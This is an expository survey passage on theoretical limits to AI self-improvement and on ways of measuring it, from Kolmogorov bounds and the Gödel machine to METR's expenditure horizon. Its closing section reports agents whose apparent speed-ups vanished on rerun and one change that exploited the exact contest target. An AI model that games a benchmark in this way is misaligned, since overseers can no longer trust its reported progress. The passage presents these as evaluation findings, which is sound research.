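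In the fictional example, suppose V0 wrote V2 without any outside information. V2's code is 50,000 bytes longer, but by Mahoney's argument its complexity can be only slightly higher than V0's. V3 memorised answers to 90 public tasks, of which V0 could solve only 50, so at least 40 of the answers presumably came from elsewhere. Those answers could add thousands of bytes to V3's complexity. Ranking the versions by complexity might therefore put V3 first, although it solves no more fresh tasks than V0.

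Like Kolmogorov complexity itself, the bound ignores running time. For example, a program might learn Go by playing against itself with a fixed sequence of random numbers. Its states after one game and after a billion games have nearly the same complexity, because "run this program for $n$ games" describes both. But the later state would be far more useful to someone who wants a strong opponent now and can't wait for the program to play a billion games.

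The same omission undermines Yampolskiy's attempt to prove recursive self-improvement impossible. Suppose that a program cannot solve some problem, modifies itself, and then solves it. The modification could count as part of the original program's method, so the original program could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. But the contradiction disappears once the claim includes a time limit. A program that can't solve a problem within an hour might take a day to rewrite itself and then solve each problem of that kind in a minute.

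Mahoney's own definitions have a related problem. Denis (2008), a list member, argued in the thread *A model of RSI* that self-rewriting is an illusion because no real boundary separates a program from its data. Mahoney agreed that, by his definitions, a self-rewriting program is no different from an ordinary program that does better with more time. An ordinary program could, after all, run the whole chain of versions inside itself.

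He suggested instead that the distinguishing feature of recursive self-improvement is that it uses only information available at the start. This excludes machine learning, education and evolution, as well as most of what happens in current self-editing agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, benchmark results guide the changes, and the language model's random choices add information too. Mahoney's bound applies to such a system only if the first version includes the benchmark, the language model and the random numbers, which would make that version very complex already.

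As the bound implies, thinking alone cannot supply facts that the starting program does not determine, such as the result of an unseen coin flip. But an agent that can read files, run experiments or search the internet does not have to rely on thinking alone.

### A limit on prediction

A very simple program is limited in one respect, the range of sequences it can learn to predict. A predictor is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each next bit. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a high complexity must itself be complex.

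For any predictor $p$, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of $p$'s guess, and $p$ never learns it. A program can generate this sequence by running $p$ and flipping each guess, so its complexity is at most $K(p) + c$, where $c$ is a constant. If $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $m$, this sequence must have complexity greater than $m$, and therefore $K(p) > m - c$.

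Together with Mahoney's bound, this limits how much an agent can improve itself in isolation. If its $n$th version can learn every sequence of complexity up to $m$, then $m$ is at most $K(P_1) + O(\log n)$, so even a million rewrites can raise the limit very little.

But the ceiling concerns learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including one designed to defeat this particular predictor. An agent could fail on that sequence and still become much better at predicting text or weather. Legg's theorem also doesn't limit how much faster a predictor can learn the sequences it is able to learn. Complexity is necessary for learning every such sequence but not sufficient, since a predictor full of random bits would be complex and useless.

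### How would the program know?

Mahoney's model includes no way for a program to establish that its successor is better. Later in the June thread, Mahoney (2008) considered tests that are hard to pass but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. He also imagined an agent that plays chess against a modified copy of itself, after which the loser is deleted. If the agents ever solved chess, these matches could not measure any further progress. Factoring problems can be made larger and larger, but Mahoney objected that people believed factoring to be hard only because many had tried and failed.

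An agent can use factoring as a test without a proof that factoring is hard. If a successor can factor numbers that its parent cannot factor in the same time, it is better at factoring. It is harder to tell whether the successor is also better at everything else the agent cares about.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber proposed in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005) that a program should answer this question by proof. The resulting design, the Gödel machine, works as follows:

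1. The machine starts with an ordinary solver and a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe its hardware, its own starting code, the costs of computation, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility function, which is usually the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.
2. While the solver works, the proof searcher generates possible replacement programs and tries to prove a specific theorem about each.
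3. The theorem is that the machine's expected utility $u$ will be higher if it switches to the replacement at a stated time $t_1$ than if it does not:

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1).$$

4. If the machine finds a proof before $t_1$, it runs the replacement at that time. The replacement may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

"Do not switch" means continuing to search, which may find something better later. Suppose the current program is worth 50 if it never changes, and switching to a replacement would fix the value at 60. If further search is certain to find a program worth 80, and searching reduces that value by 5, then not switching is worth 75. The machine should therefore reject the replacement, even though it is better than the current program.

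Schmidhuber (2009) concludes in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", because the comparison already includes every later option. The theorem shows only that switching now beats waiting, given the utility function and axioms and assuming the axioms are consistent. The machine may still be far from the best possible program, and if its axioms about the world are false, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite.

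The rule also protects the machine's goal, because the machine uses its present utility function to evaluate any proposal to replace that function. A rewrite that would bring huge rewards under a new function must still be worth making under the old one.

If a rewrite would be exactly as good later as it is now, the machine can never prove that switching now is strictly better, and it may put off the change forever. Yampolskiy lists this problem as the procrastination paradox. Schmidhuber's relaxed version of the rule replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine can switch as soon as it proves that switching is at least as good as waiting, but this also allows changes that bring no improvement.

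### Why few rewrites come with proofs

Some proofs are easy. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only needs to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. It might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change. In the fictional example, V1 would be a good candidate for a proof, because it gives the same outputs as V0 in less time.

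It is much harder to prove that V2 is an improvement. V2 solves more tasks, so a proof would need axioms about which tasks the agent will face and what makes an answer correct. For a coding agent, these axioms would have to cover the behaviour of a language model with billions of weights and the requests of future users. Nobody has such axioms, and a change can work very well in practice even if the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the change is an improvement.

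Finding a proof also takes time. The initial searcher runs many small proof-writing programs in turn, giving longer ones an exponentially smaller share of the time. Schmidhuber shows that this is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If there are 64 possible instructions, a proof-writing program of 20 instructions gets a share of $1/64^{20}$, so the search takes roughly $10^{36}$ times as long as running that program alone. The machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but it has to find the first proof with the initial searcher.

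Even unlimited time would not be enough to prove that every better rewrite is better. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. These can include statements of the form "this rewrite is better."

People routinely improve software by testing it, without proving that their changes are useful. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that these limits should not worry us because, without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine also judge their rewrites by test results instead of proofs. This lets them accept changes like V2, but without the guarantee a proof would give.

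### Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem

Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

No procedure can always tell from a program's code whether it plays excellent chess, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved it unsolvable. Given any program X, we can build a new program that first runs X and then plays excellent chess. The new program plays excellent chess only if X finishes, so anyone who could always recognise excellent chess programs from their code could also tell whether X finishes.

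Yampolskiy applies Rice's theorem to a search through all possible programs, which would have to recognise the intelligent ones. He accepts that the problem does not arise in the same way for programs that someone designed for a specific purpose. The theorem allows proofs about particular programs, and procedures that sometimes answer "don't know". It also allows anyone to run a program for a million steps to see what it does. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited lifetime will meet only a limited number of events.

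Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can certify its own proofs. If a system strong enough for arithmetic proves the sentence "if this system proves S, then S is true", then by the theorem it also proves S. A system that proved such a sentence for every S would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove that all its own proofs lead to true conclusions.

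This matters when an agent considers a successor that will use the same system to judge further rewrites. The agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves to be an improvement really is one, but Löb's theorem rules out that general proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. The agent could give its successor a weaker system that its own system can prove reliable, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than the last.

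Despite this obstacle, the system's proofs may still be correct, and an agent can still prove particular facts about a particular successor. A rewrite like V1 may avoid the obstacle entirely, since the agent only has to show that the new code does the same thing sooner. An agent could also trust its axioms, much as mathematicians do, because they have never led to a contradiction, but it would then rely on experience as well as proof.

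### A test that is always right

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the improvement loop. It defines a gate as an automatic procedure that receives the current agent $p$ and a candidate $q$, and always finishes with "accept" or "reject". The candidate is an improvement if $J(q) > J(p)$, where $J$ is an agent's true score and may be impossible to compute. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

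Their first theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs. To prove this, let a program's true score be 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The current agent outputs 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than the current agent. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

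Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their second theorem goes further by covering a task that seems easier. A searcher receives the program that generates the candidates and only has to return one improvement if there is any. The searcher can still fail, because the generator's list can contain one real candidate, which outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if not, followed by endless copies of the current agent.

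Adding randomness to the gate does not help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of the kind they describe.

All of these are worst-case results. They don't show that self-improvement is impossible, or that a gate will often be wrong about ordinary candidates, few of which are designed to do worse when accepted. Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, because a gate that rejects everything is sound.

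The Gödel machine is a more useful sound gate, if its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues prove that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements under their simple score. This result depends on current agents that run forever. If the current agent visibly outputs 0, a record of the candidate's run is enough to prove any real improvement. But if the current agent never finishes, its score is 0 and running it can never confirm that. Under more realistic scores, which depend on behaviour over unlimited inputs, missing proofs are also a problem for agents that finish.

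### What a time limit makes possible

The impossibility disappears if the gate only has to evaluate a limited amount. In Moser and colleagues' third theorem, a program gets credit only for an answer within $T$ steps, and the gate tests at most $B$ candidates, each generated within a time limit. It runs every candidate for up to $T$ steps and returns the first that scores higher than the current agent. This procedure always finishes, returns only candidates with a higher bounded score, and finds one whenever the $B$ candidates include one. All three theorems have computer-checked proofs in the language Lean.

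The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself to do the opposite of what the gate decides. The gate takes more than $T$ steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

Coding benchmarks with time limits work in much the same way. Evaluating an agent that interacts with an environment exactly also requires finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on computation in each round, and probabilities and rewards that a program can calculate as exact fractions. Even then, the evaluation may be too slow to be practical. With 10 possible observations in each of 20 rounds, there can be $10^{20}$ histories to check, so an experimenter would have to test a sample and accept some risk of error.

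The guarantee also covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites in which the bounded score rises every time while the score without a time limit falls. Each rewrite makes one slow correct answer fast and replaces another slow correct answer with a wrong one. With 100 tasks, the series looks like this:

| Rewrites accepted | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct with unlimited time |
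|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The gate's decisions are all correct by its own standard, and no candidate tries to trick it. A user who needs every answer within the limit has gained 50 useful answers, but one who can wait has lost 50. To catch such losses, Moser and colleagues recommend retesting the agent from time to time with a larger time limit.

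## Measures that count time and memory

A time limit is a crude way to account for computation, because an answer within the limit gets full credit and one that arrives a second later gets none. Other measures lower the score gradually as an agent uses more time and memory, or leave the penalty to the environment. It is easiest to start with a measure that ignores both time and memory, then add the penalties step by step.

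### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a formula. They use the setting of Hutter's theorem on prediction and action. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The environment determines what earns reward, so the same setting covers winning at chess and finding a way out of a maze. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

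$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\mu$ is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of the exchange.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with every extra bit of description.

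The weights strongly favour simple environments. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. Earning half the possible reward in the first adds 512 times as much to an agent's score as earning all of it in the second. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue that a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

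The justification given for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers but continues with 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well in simple environments, and the weights give it a higher score for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

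The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Switching languages changes every $K(\mu)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits can change the weights greatly. In a language where a single bit stood for chess, chess would carry at least half of the total weight, and Deep Blue would receive a high intelligence score. Legg and Hutter accept that a change of language can reverse the ranking of two agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the language is simple.

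### AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent of Hutter's theorem, has the highest possible universal intelligence. At each turn it considers every environment in $E$ and weighs it by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then works through all possible future exchanges and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this, because no algorithm computes $K$. Even if the values of $K$ were known, the calculation over possible futures would be far too large to carry out.

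The formula does not penalize slowness. The environment waits for each action, however long the agent takes, so $V_\mu^\pi$ depends on turns, not seconds. In the fictional example, V0 and V1 give the same outputs, so they have exactly the same universal intelligence, as would a version that gave those outputs a billion times more slowly.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention it. If it is avoidable, then a machine with vastly more computing power could be extremely intelligent, and it would be odd to deny this because of the power it used. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. This is a reasonable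 view of what "intelligence" means, but ignoring resources is a serious gap when tracking a self-modifying agent, since many useful rewrites save time or memory without changing any answers.

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) had already described a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time. Each turn, it runs every program of up to $l$ bits for $t$ steps and uses formal proofs to choose among their outputs. This takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per turn. To cover programs the size of V0, $l$ would have to be 800,000, and $2^{800{,}000}$ has about 241,000 digits.

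Measuring universal intelligence is a little easier than maximising it. *Universal Intelligence* suggests generating random programs, using them as environments, and combining the agent's scores. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Some random programs never finish, so a practical test needs a time limit. However, that limit applies to the environments, and an agent's own speed still need not affect its score.

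### Levin's complexity

In symbols, Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left\{ \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) \right\}.$$

Here $p$ ranges over programs that output the string $x$, $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits, and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it runs. For a 100-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, the sum is $100 + \log_2 1{,}024 = 110$.

The logarithm makes sense if someone has to find the program by blind search. Suppose the search divides its time as the Gödel machine's initial proof searcher does, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a share of $2^{-\ell}$. If the program needs $t$ steps, the whole search takes about $2^\ell \cdot t$ steps, and the logarithm of that number is $\ell + \log_2 t$. Doubling the running time therefore adds one bit to the measure, because it delays the search as much as making the program one bit longer would.

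Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is computable. A program that simply prints $x$ sets an upper limit on the answer. Any program 10 bits shorter than that limit can run for at most 1,024 steps before its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time exceeds the limit. The same reasoning limits the running time of every other program, so there are only finitely many steps to check, although usually far too many in practice.

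Legg and Hutter's survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes one practical use, the C-Test. People or machines taking the test continue sequences, as in an IQ test, and the difficulty of each question is graded by Levin's complexity. The survey also suggests replacing $K$ with $Kt$ in universal intelligence. That would make the weights computable, but it would count only the time needed to run the environment, so V0 and V1 would still tie.

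We can count an agent's own time by applying Levin's idea to the fictional agent's compression score, adding the logarithm of running time to the combined size of the program and the encoded text. The table assumes that each version's speed relative to V0 is the same on the text as on tasks.

| Version | Program + text + log time, compared with V0 (bits) | Fresh tasks solved per hour |
|---|---|---|
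| V0, starting version | 0 | 180 |
| V1, faster | −2.3 | 900 |
| V2, larger and better | −99,998 | 54 |
| V3, memorised answers | +160,000 | 180 |

V2 saves 12,500 bytes, or 100,000 bits, and its fourfold slowdown offsets only $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of that. V1 gains $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits by running five times as fast. V2 would lose its advantage over V0 only if it ran about $2^{100{,}000}$ times slower. The ranking by tasks per hour is different. V0 can attempt 360 tasks in an hour and solves half of them, V1 can attempt 1,800, and V2 can attempt only 90 and solves 54.

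The logarithmic penalty suits someone who must still search for the program, but it hardly matters to a user who already has the program and is waiting for its answers. Tasks per hour fits that user better, but an agent could raise it by giving up on difficult tasks. A version that solved only 5 tasks in 100 but spent a tenth of a second on each would solve 1,800 an hour, twice as many as V1, for as long as fresh tasks kept coming. Someone with 100 tasks to finish overnight would choose V2, which needs 67 minutes and solves the most. No fixed trade-off between speed and quality is right for all of these people.

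### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, both computer scientists, let the utility function set the rate. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), compare four standards of rationality:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Since choosing takes time, no real agent can do this except in trivial environments.
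- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that was right when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.
- An agent with metalevel rationality performs the best possible computations before each action. But working out which computations are best also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

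Only bounded optimality applies to whole programs instead of single actions or deliberations, so some program can always meet it. In symbols, the best program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in those environments. The environment keeps changing while the program thinks, so a slow program pays for its slowness through whatever it misses.

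Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is $2^{26}$ bits, so the memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, including the clock, and is therefore bounded-optimal, even though nobody knows which one it is.

The definition is easier to apply to small problems. Suppose one procedure gives an answer of quality 0.5 after 5 seconds, and another takes 7 seconds to give an answer of quality 0.7. The deadline falls at a random moment within 10 seconds, and a late answer is worth nothing. The quicker procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The more accurate one's value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the values become 0.375 and 0.455, so the more accurate procedure is better. A self-modifying agent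 could therefore make a rewrite that improves its performance on one computer but reduces it on another.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives at an unpredictable time. It could choose among 40 neural networks, with the slower ones being more accurate. The best program ran several networks in order, starting with a quick one, and used the best answer available when time ran out. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, this program needed no extra computing power to do roughly 7% better than the best single network.

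The same approach determines whether V1 or V2 is better. If each second of running time uses up a fraction $c$ of the value of a solved task, an attempt is worth its chance of solving the task minus $c$ times the seconds spent. That is $0.5 - 2c$ for V1 and $0.6 - 40c$ for V2, so V2 is better whenever $c$ is below about 0.0026. If a solved task is worth $10, V2 is better as long as running time costs less than about $95 an hour.

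Bounded optimality defines precisely what it means to do as well as possible with given resources. But nobody can identify $l_{\text{opt}}$ for any realistic agent, so nobody can measure how far the agent falls short of it. An experimenter can instead estimate $V$ for two versions of the agent on the same machine. Benchmarks that give every coding agent the same budget do this roughly. Keeping the machine fixed also prevents a hardware upgrade from being mistaken for better code.

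Russell and Subramanian thought the strict standard might be too strong for general theorems, so they added a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as any program does on the original machine. This makes proofs easier, but it ignores constant factors, so V1's fivefold speed-up would not count as progress.

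### An agent that writes its own successor

None of these measures explicitly represents self-modification. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who devised the Simpleton Gambit, built one that does in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). The paper first combines universal intelligence with bounded optimality, then removes the separation between the agent and its environment in two further steps.

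The starting point is an agent that rewrites itself every turn. Its policy, meaning all of its code and memory, receives the latest observation and must output both an action and the policy for the next turn. It has a fixed number of computing steps and bits to do this, and default values apply if it fails to finish. The new policy can be identical to the old one or differ only slightly, perhaps because it now contains the latest observation, so even remembering something is a small self-modification in this model.

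The agent's value is the utility it earns this turn plus the value of its successor, averaged over everything that might happen. An agent therefore scores badly if it acts well this turn but writes a poor successor, or if it uses all its steps planning a better successor and has none left for choosing an action.

Next, Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's code. The agent only proposes a successor, and the environment returns the policy that actually runs, which might be a faithful copy, a damaged one, or something better. The people who maintain an agent are part of its environment, so such an agent could in principle predict that they will install more efficient code. AIXI cannot, because in its model nothing outside it can change its code. The Gödel machine can't either, unless someone adds a special procedure for outside proposals. At this stage, an imaginary device still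 does all of the agent's thinking instantly and without using any resources.

Finally, they remove that device and let the environment compute the agent. Any real program works this way, because it runs on chips in the same physical world it acts on. The model no longer needs a time limit, since the world determines how much computing gets done. An agent might get more done by improving its own hardware. The only remaining limit is $\tilde l$, the number of bits the programmers are prepared to put into the first version. After that, the agent can grow as large as the world allows.

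The best first version and its value are then

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1),$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right].$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent, including its code and memory, at time $t$. $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of states before $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including $t$.
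- $\Pi$ is the set of all possible states, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of those that fit into $\tilde l$ bits.
- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world puts the agent in state $\pi_t$ after the earlier states.
- $u$ is the utility function, with values from 0 to 1.
- $\gamma_t$ says how much utility at time $t$ counts. These weights add up to a finite total, so that the value is finite too.

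In words, the equation considers every state that the world might put the agent in next. For each one, it adds the utility at that moment to the value of everything that follows, and it averages the results by probability. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, writes the same quantity more simply, for a utility function that looks only at the current state:

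$$V = \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\sum_t \gamma_t\, u(\pi_t)\right].$$

The equation no longer includes actions or observations, which are now just ways the agent's state and the rest of the world affect each other.

### The heart in the grid

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life. The world is a grid of cells that are either live or dead, and a fixed rule updates every cell at each step according to its neighbours. The first version of the agent is a square of $\tilde l$ cells that the programmers fill in. They have no control over the cells around it. Everything the agent does follows from the grid's rule, because no separate computer runs it.

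One small pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart is intact and 0 once it is gone. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best first version is the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average. If the heart survives each step with probability 0.9, it lasts about 10 steps on average. With probability 0.99, it lasts about 100.

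To survive, the agent may have to detect and avoid gliders, which may require learning. It may drift far from the square where it started, or spread until the boundary between agent and world is unclear. The agent's code need not contain the utility function. Orseau and Ring add that the only choice in this model is the programmers' choice of the first version, since the grid's rule determines everything after that.

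### What the value equation rewards

This measure does not penalize the use of time and memory separately. A slow agent loses value only if something bad happens while it is thinking, so a speed-up like V1's raises an agent's value only as much as speed helps in that particular world. The measure does not reward rewriting in itself either, and a program that never changes could score highest. In a grid with no gliders, a heart made of four live cells in a square would get the maximum value without computing anything, because the Game of Life's rule leaves that square unchanged forever. A high value is therefore a sign of intelligence only if the world is demanding. An agent's value can also rise because fewer gliders reach it, so a comparison of two versions has to use the same $\rho$.

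Orseau and Ring believe that their equation "precisely represents the goal" of anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence in our world. It has much merit as an ideal, but nobody can use it to grade an actual agent. The sum covers every possible future of the world, and if $\rho$ includes every computable environment, as they recommend, no algorithm can calculate it. However, they point out that the best version of their initial resource-limited agent would be an ordinary program that a computer could run. That program exists, as does the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, but nobody has a way to find either one.

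The value also depends on $\rho$ and $u$, which someone has to choose. For $\rho$, Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior biased by all the knowledge we consider relevant. This brings back the dispute over Occam's razor, and they admit that "we greatly lack insight" into the true $\rho$, which is the universe we live in. For $u$, they mention counting the live cells in the whole grid as an alternative to protecting the heart. A first version that was excellent at hiding from gliders could be useless by that measure.

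Another problem arises when the environment can read the agent's code. For any agent, there is an environment that recognises it and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. Changing one irrelevant line of the agent's code would turn total failure into complete success in that environment, without improving the agent. Because such an environment exists for every agent, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. An agent could still be best on average, and a sensible prior would give very little weight to an environment designed to make one program fail.

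### When the agent has to judge its successor

Orseau and Ring use their equation to evaluate an agent from outside. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that the same equation also describes the goal of a self-improving agent choosing its next version. Such an agent has to do the evaluation from inside the world and reason about successors that may be better at reasoning than it is.

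One proposed design gives an agent a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. A suggestion can be an ordinary action or a new version of the agent with the same design.

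Suppose first that the agent has an axiom that whatever its future versions prove is true. Its goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when, and its default action is to press it now. It reasons that if it waits, the next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is as good as pressing it now, and the agent waits. The next version has the same code and is in the same situation, so it waits too, and nobody ever presses the button. This is a case of the procrastination paradox.

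If the agent has only the standard axioms of mathematics, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that its successor's proofs are reliable, so it cannot use such a proof to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. In the button example this helps, because the agent can't justify waiting and therefore presses the button. Any fix for the excessive caution must not bring back the procrastination.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial fixes. The first gives each successor a weaker axiom system, so an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. The second, more promising fix uses an infinite sequence of systems, each of which can prove that the next is sound for a limited class of statements. This class includes statements about what happens up to any given time, such as that the AI has not destroyed the world by then. Discounted utility can be expressed in this form,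 so an agent could keep approving rewrites indefinitely.

Fallenstein and Soares did not manage to extend their results to the Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite is better than keeping its present software. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and the proofs it happened to find might lead it to the best possible policy. Since it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any other action is strictly better than keeping its present software. They left a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

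These objections challenge the equation as a decision rule but weaken it much less as a measure. Orseau and Ring had already noted that their framework avoids self-reference by computing each agent's value and picking the highest, whether or not that agent can reason about itself. An experimenter who runs two versions and compares the results avoids self-reference in the same way. The button argument also assumes an agent that is completely indifferent to delay. If the agent even slightly preferred to press the button sooner, waiting would be worse than pressing it now.

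But the difficulty also arises outside formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that nearly the same paradox arose in a system based on probabilities. It is one of several obstacles facing any agent that is part of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys these obstacles, including the need for the agent's model of the world to fit inside that world.

### The expenditure horizon

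In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed converting all resources into money, a much more practical way of counting them. An agent's expenditure horizon on an optimisation problem is the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the researchers with a smaller budget and less with a larger one. The budget can include fees for using the AI model, computing time for experiments, and wages.

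Finding the expenditure horizon requires curves showing how much improvement an agent and people each achieve at different levels of spending. Suppose that people achieve a 1% improvement for every $2,500, while an agent achieves 1.2% with its first $1,000 and then finds nothing more. People would achieve only 0.4% with $1,000 but would match the agent's 1.2% with $3,000, which is therefore the expenditure horizon.

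METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Two of the most productive contributors told METR that six of their contributions, which together saved 9.8%, had taken about 142 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates of the work behind the other records and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

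METR then had six AI models work on the record from March 2026, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Each run could last five days and cost up to $10,000, and experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost in most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% by the end of its run. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had little effect on progress in this contest. It estimates the total human effort in the contest at around $250,000.

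Even the confirmed speed-ups overstate what the agents contributed. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network once the target was nearly reached, a trick that works for little besides this exact target. Recall from training can also inflate the horizon. When METR started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", which it had evidently learned about in training. METR then moved the starting point to a record whose successors the models did not appear to recall.

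The result is also very sensitive to the estimate of what human work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR describes the ranking of the models as roughly stable, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest cost. The dollar figures are best used to compare versions under one set of assumptions.

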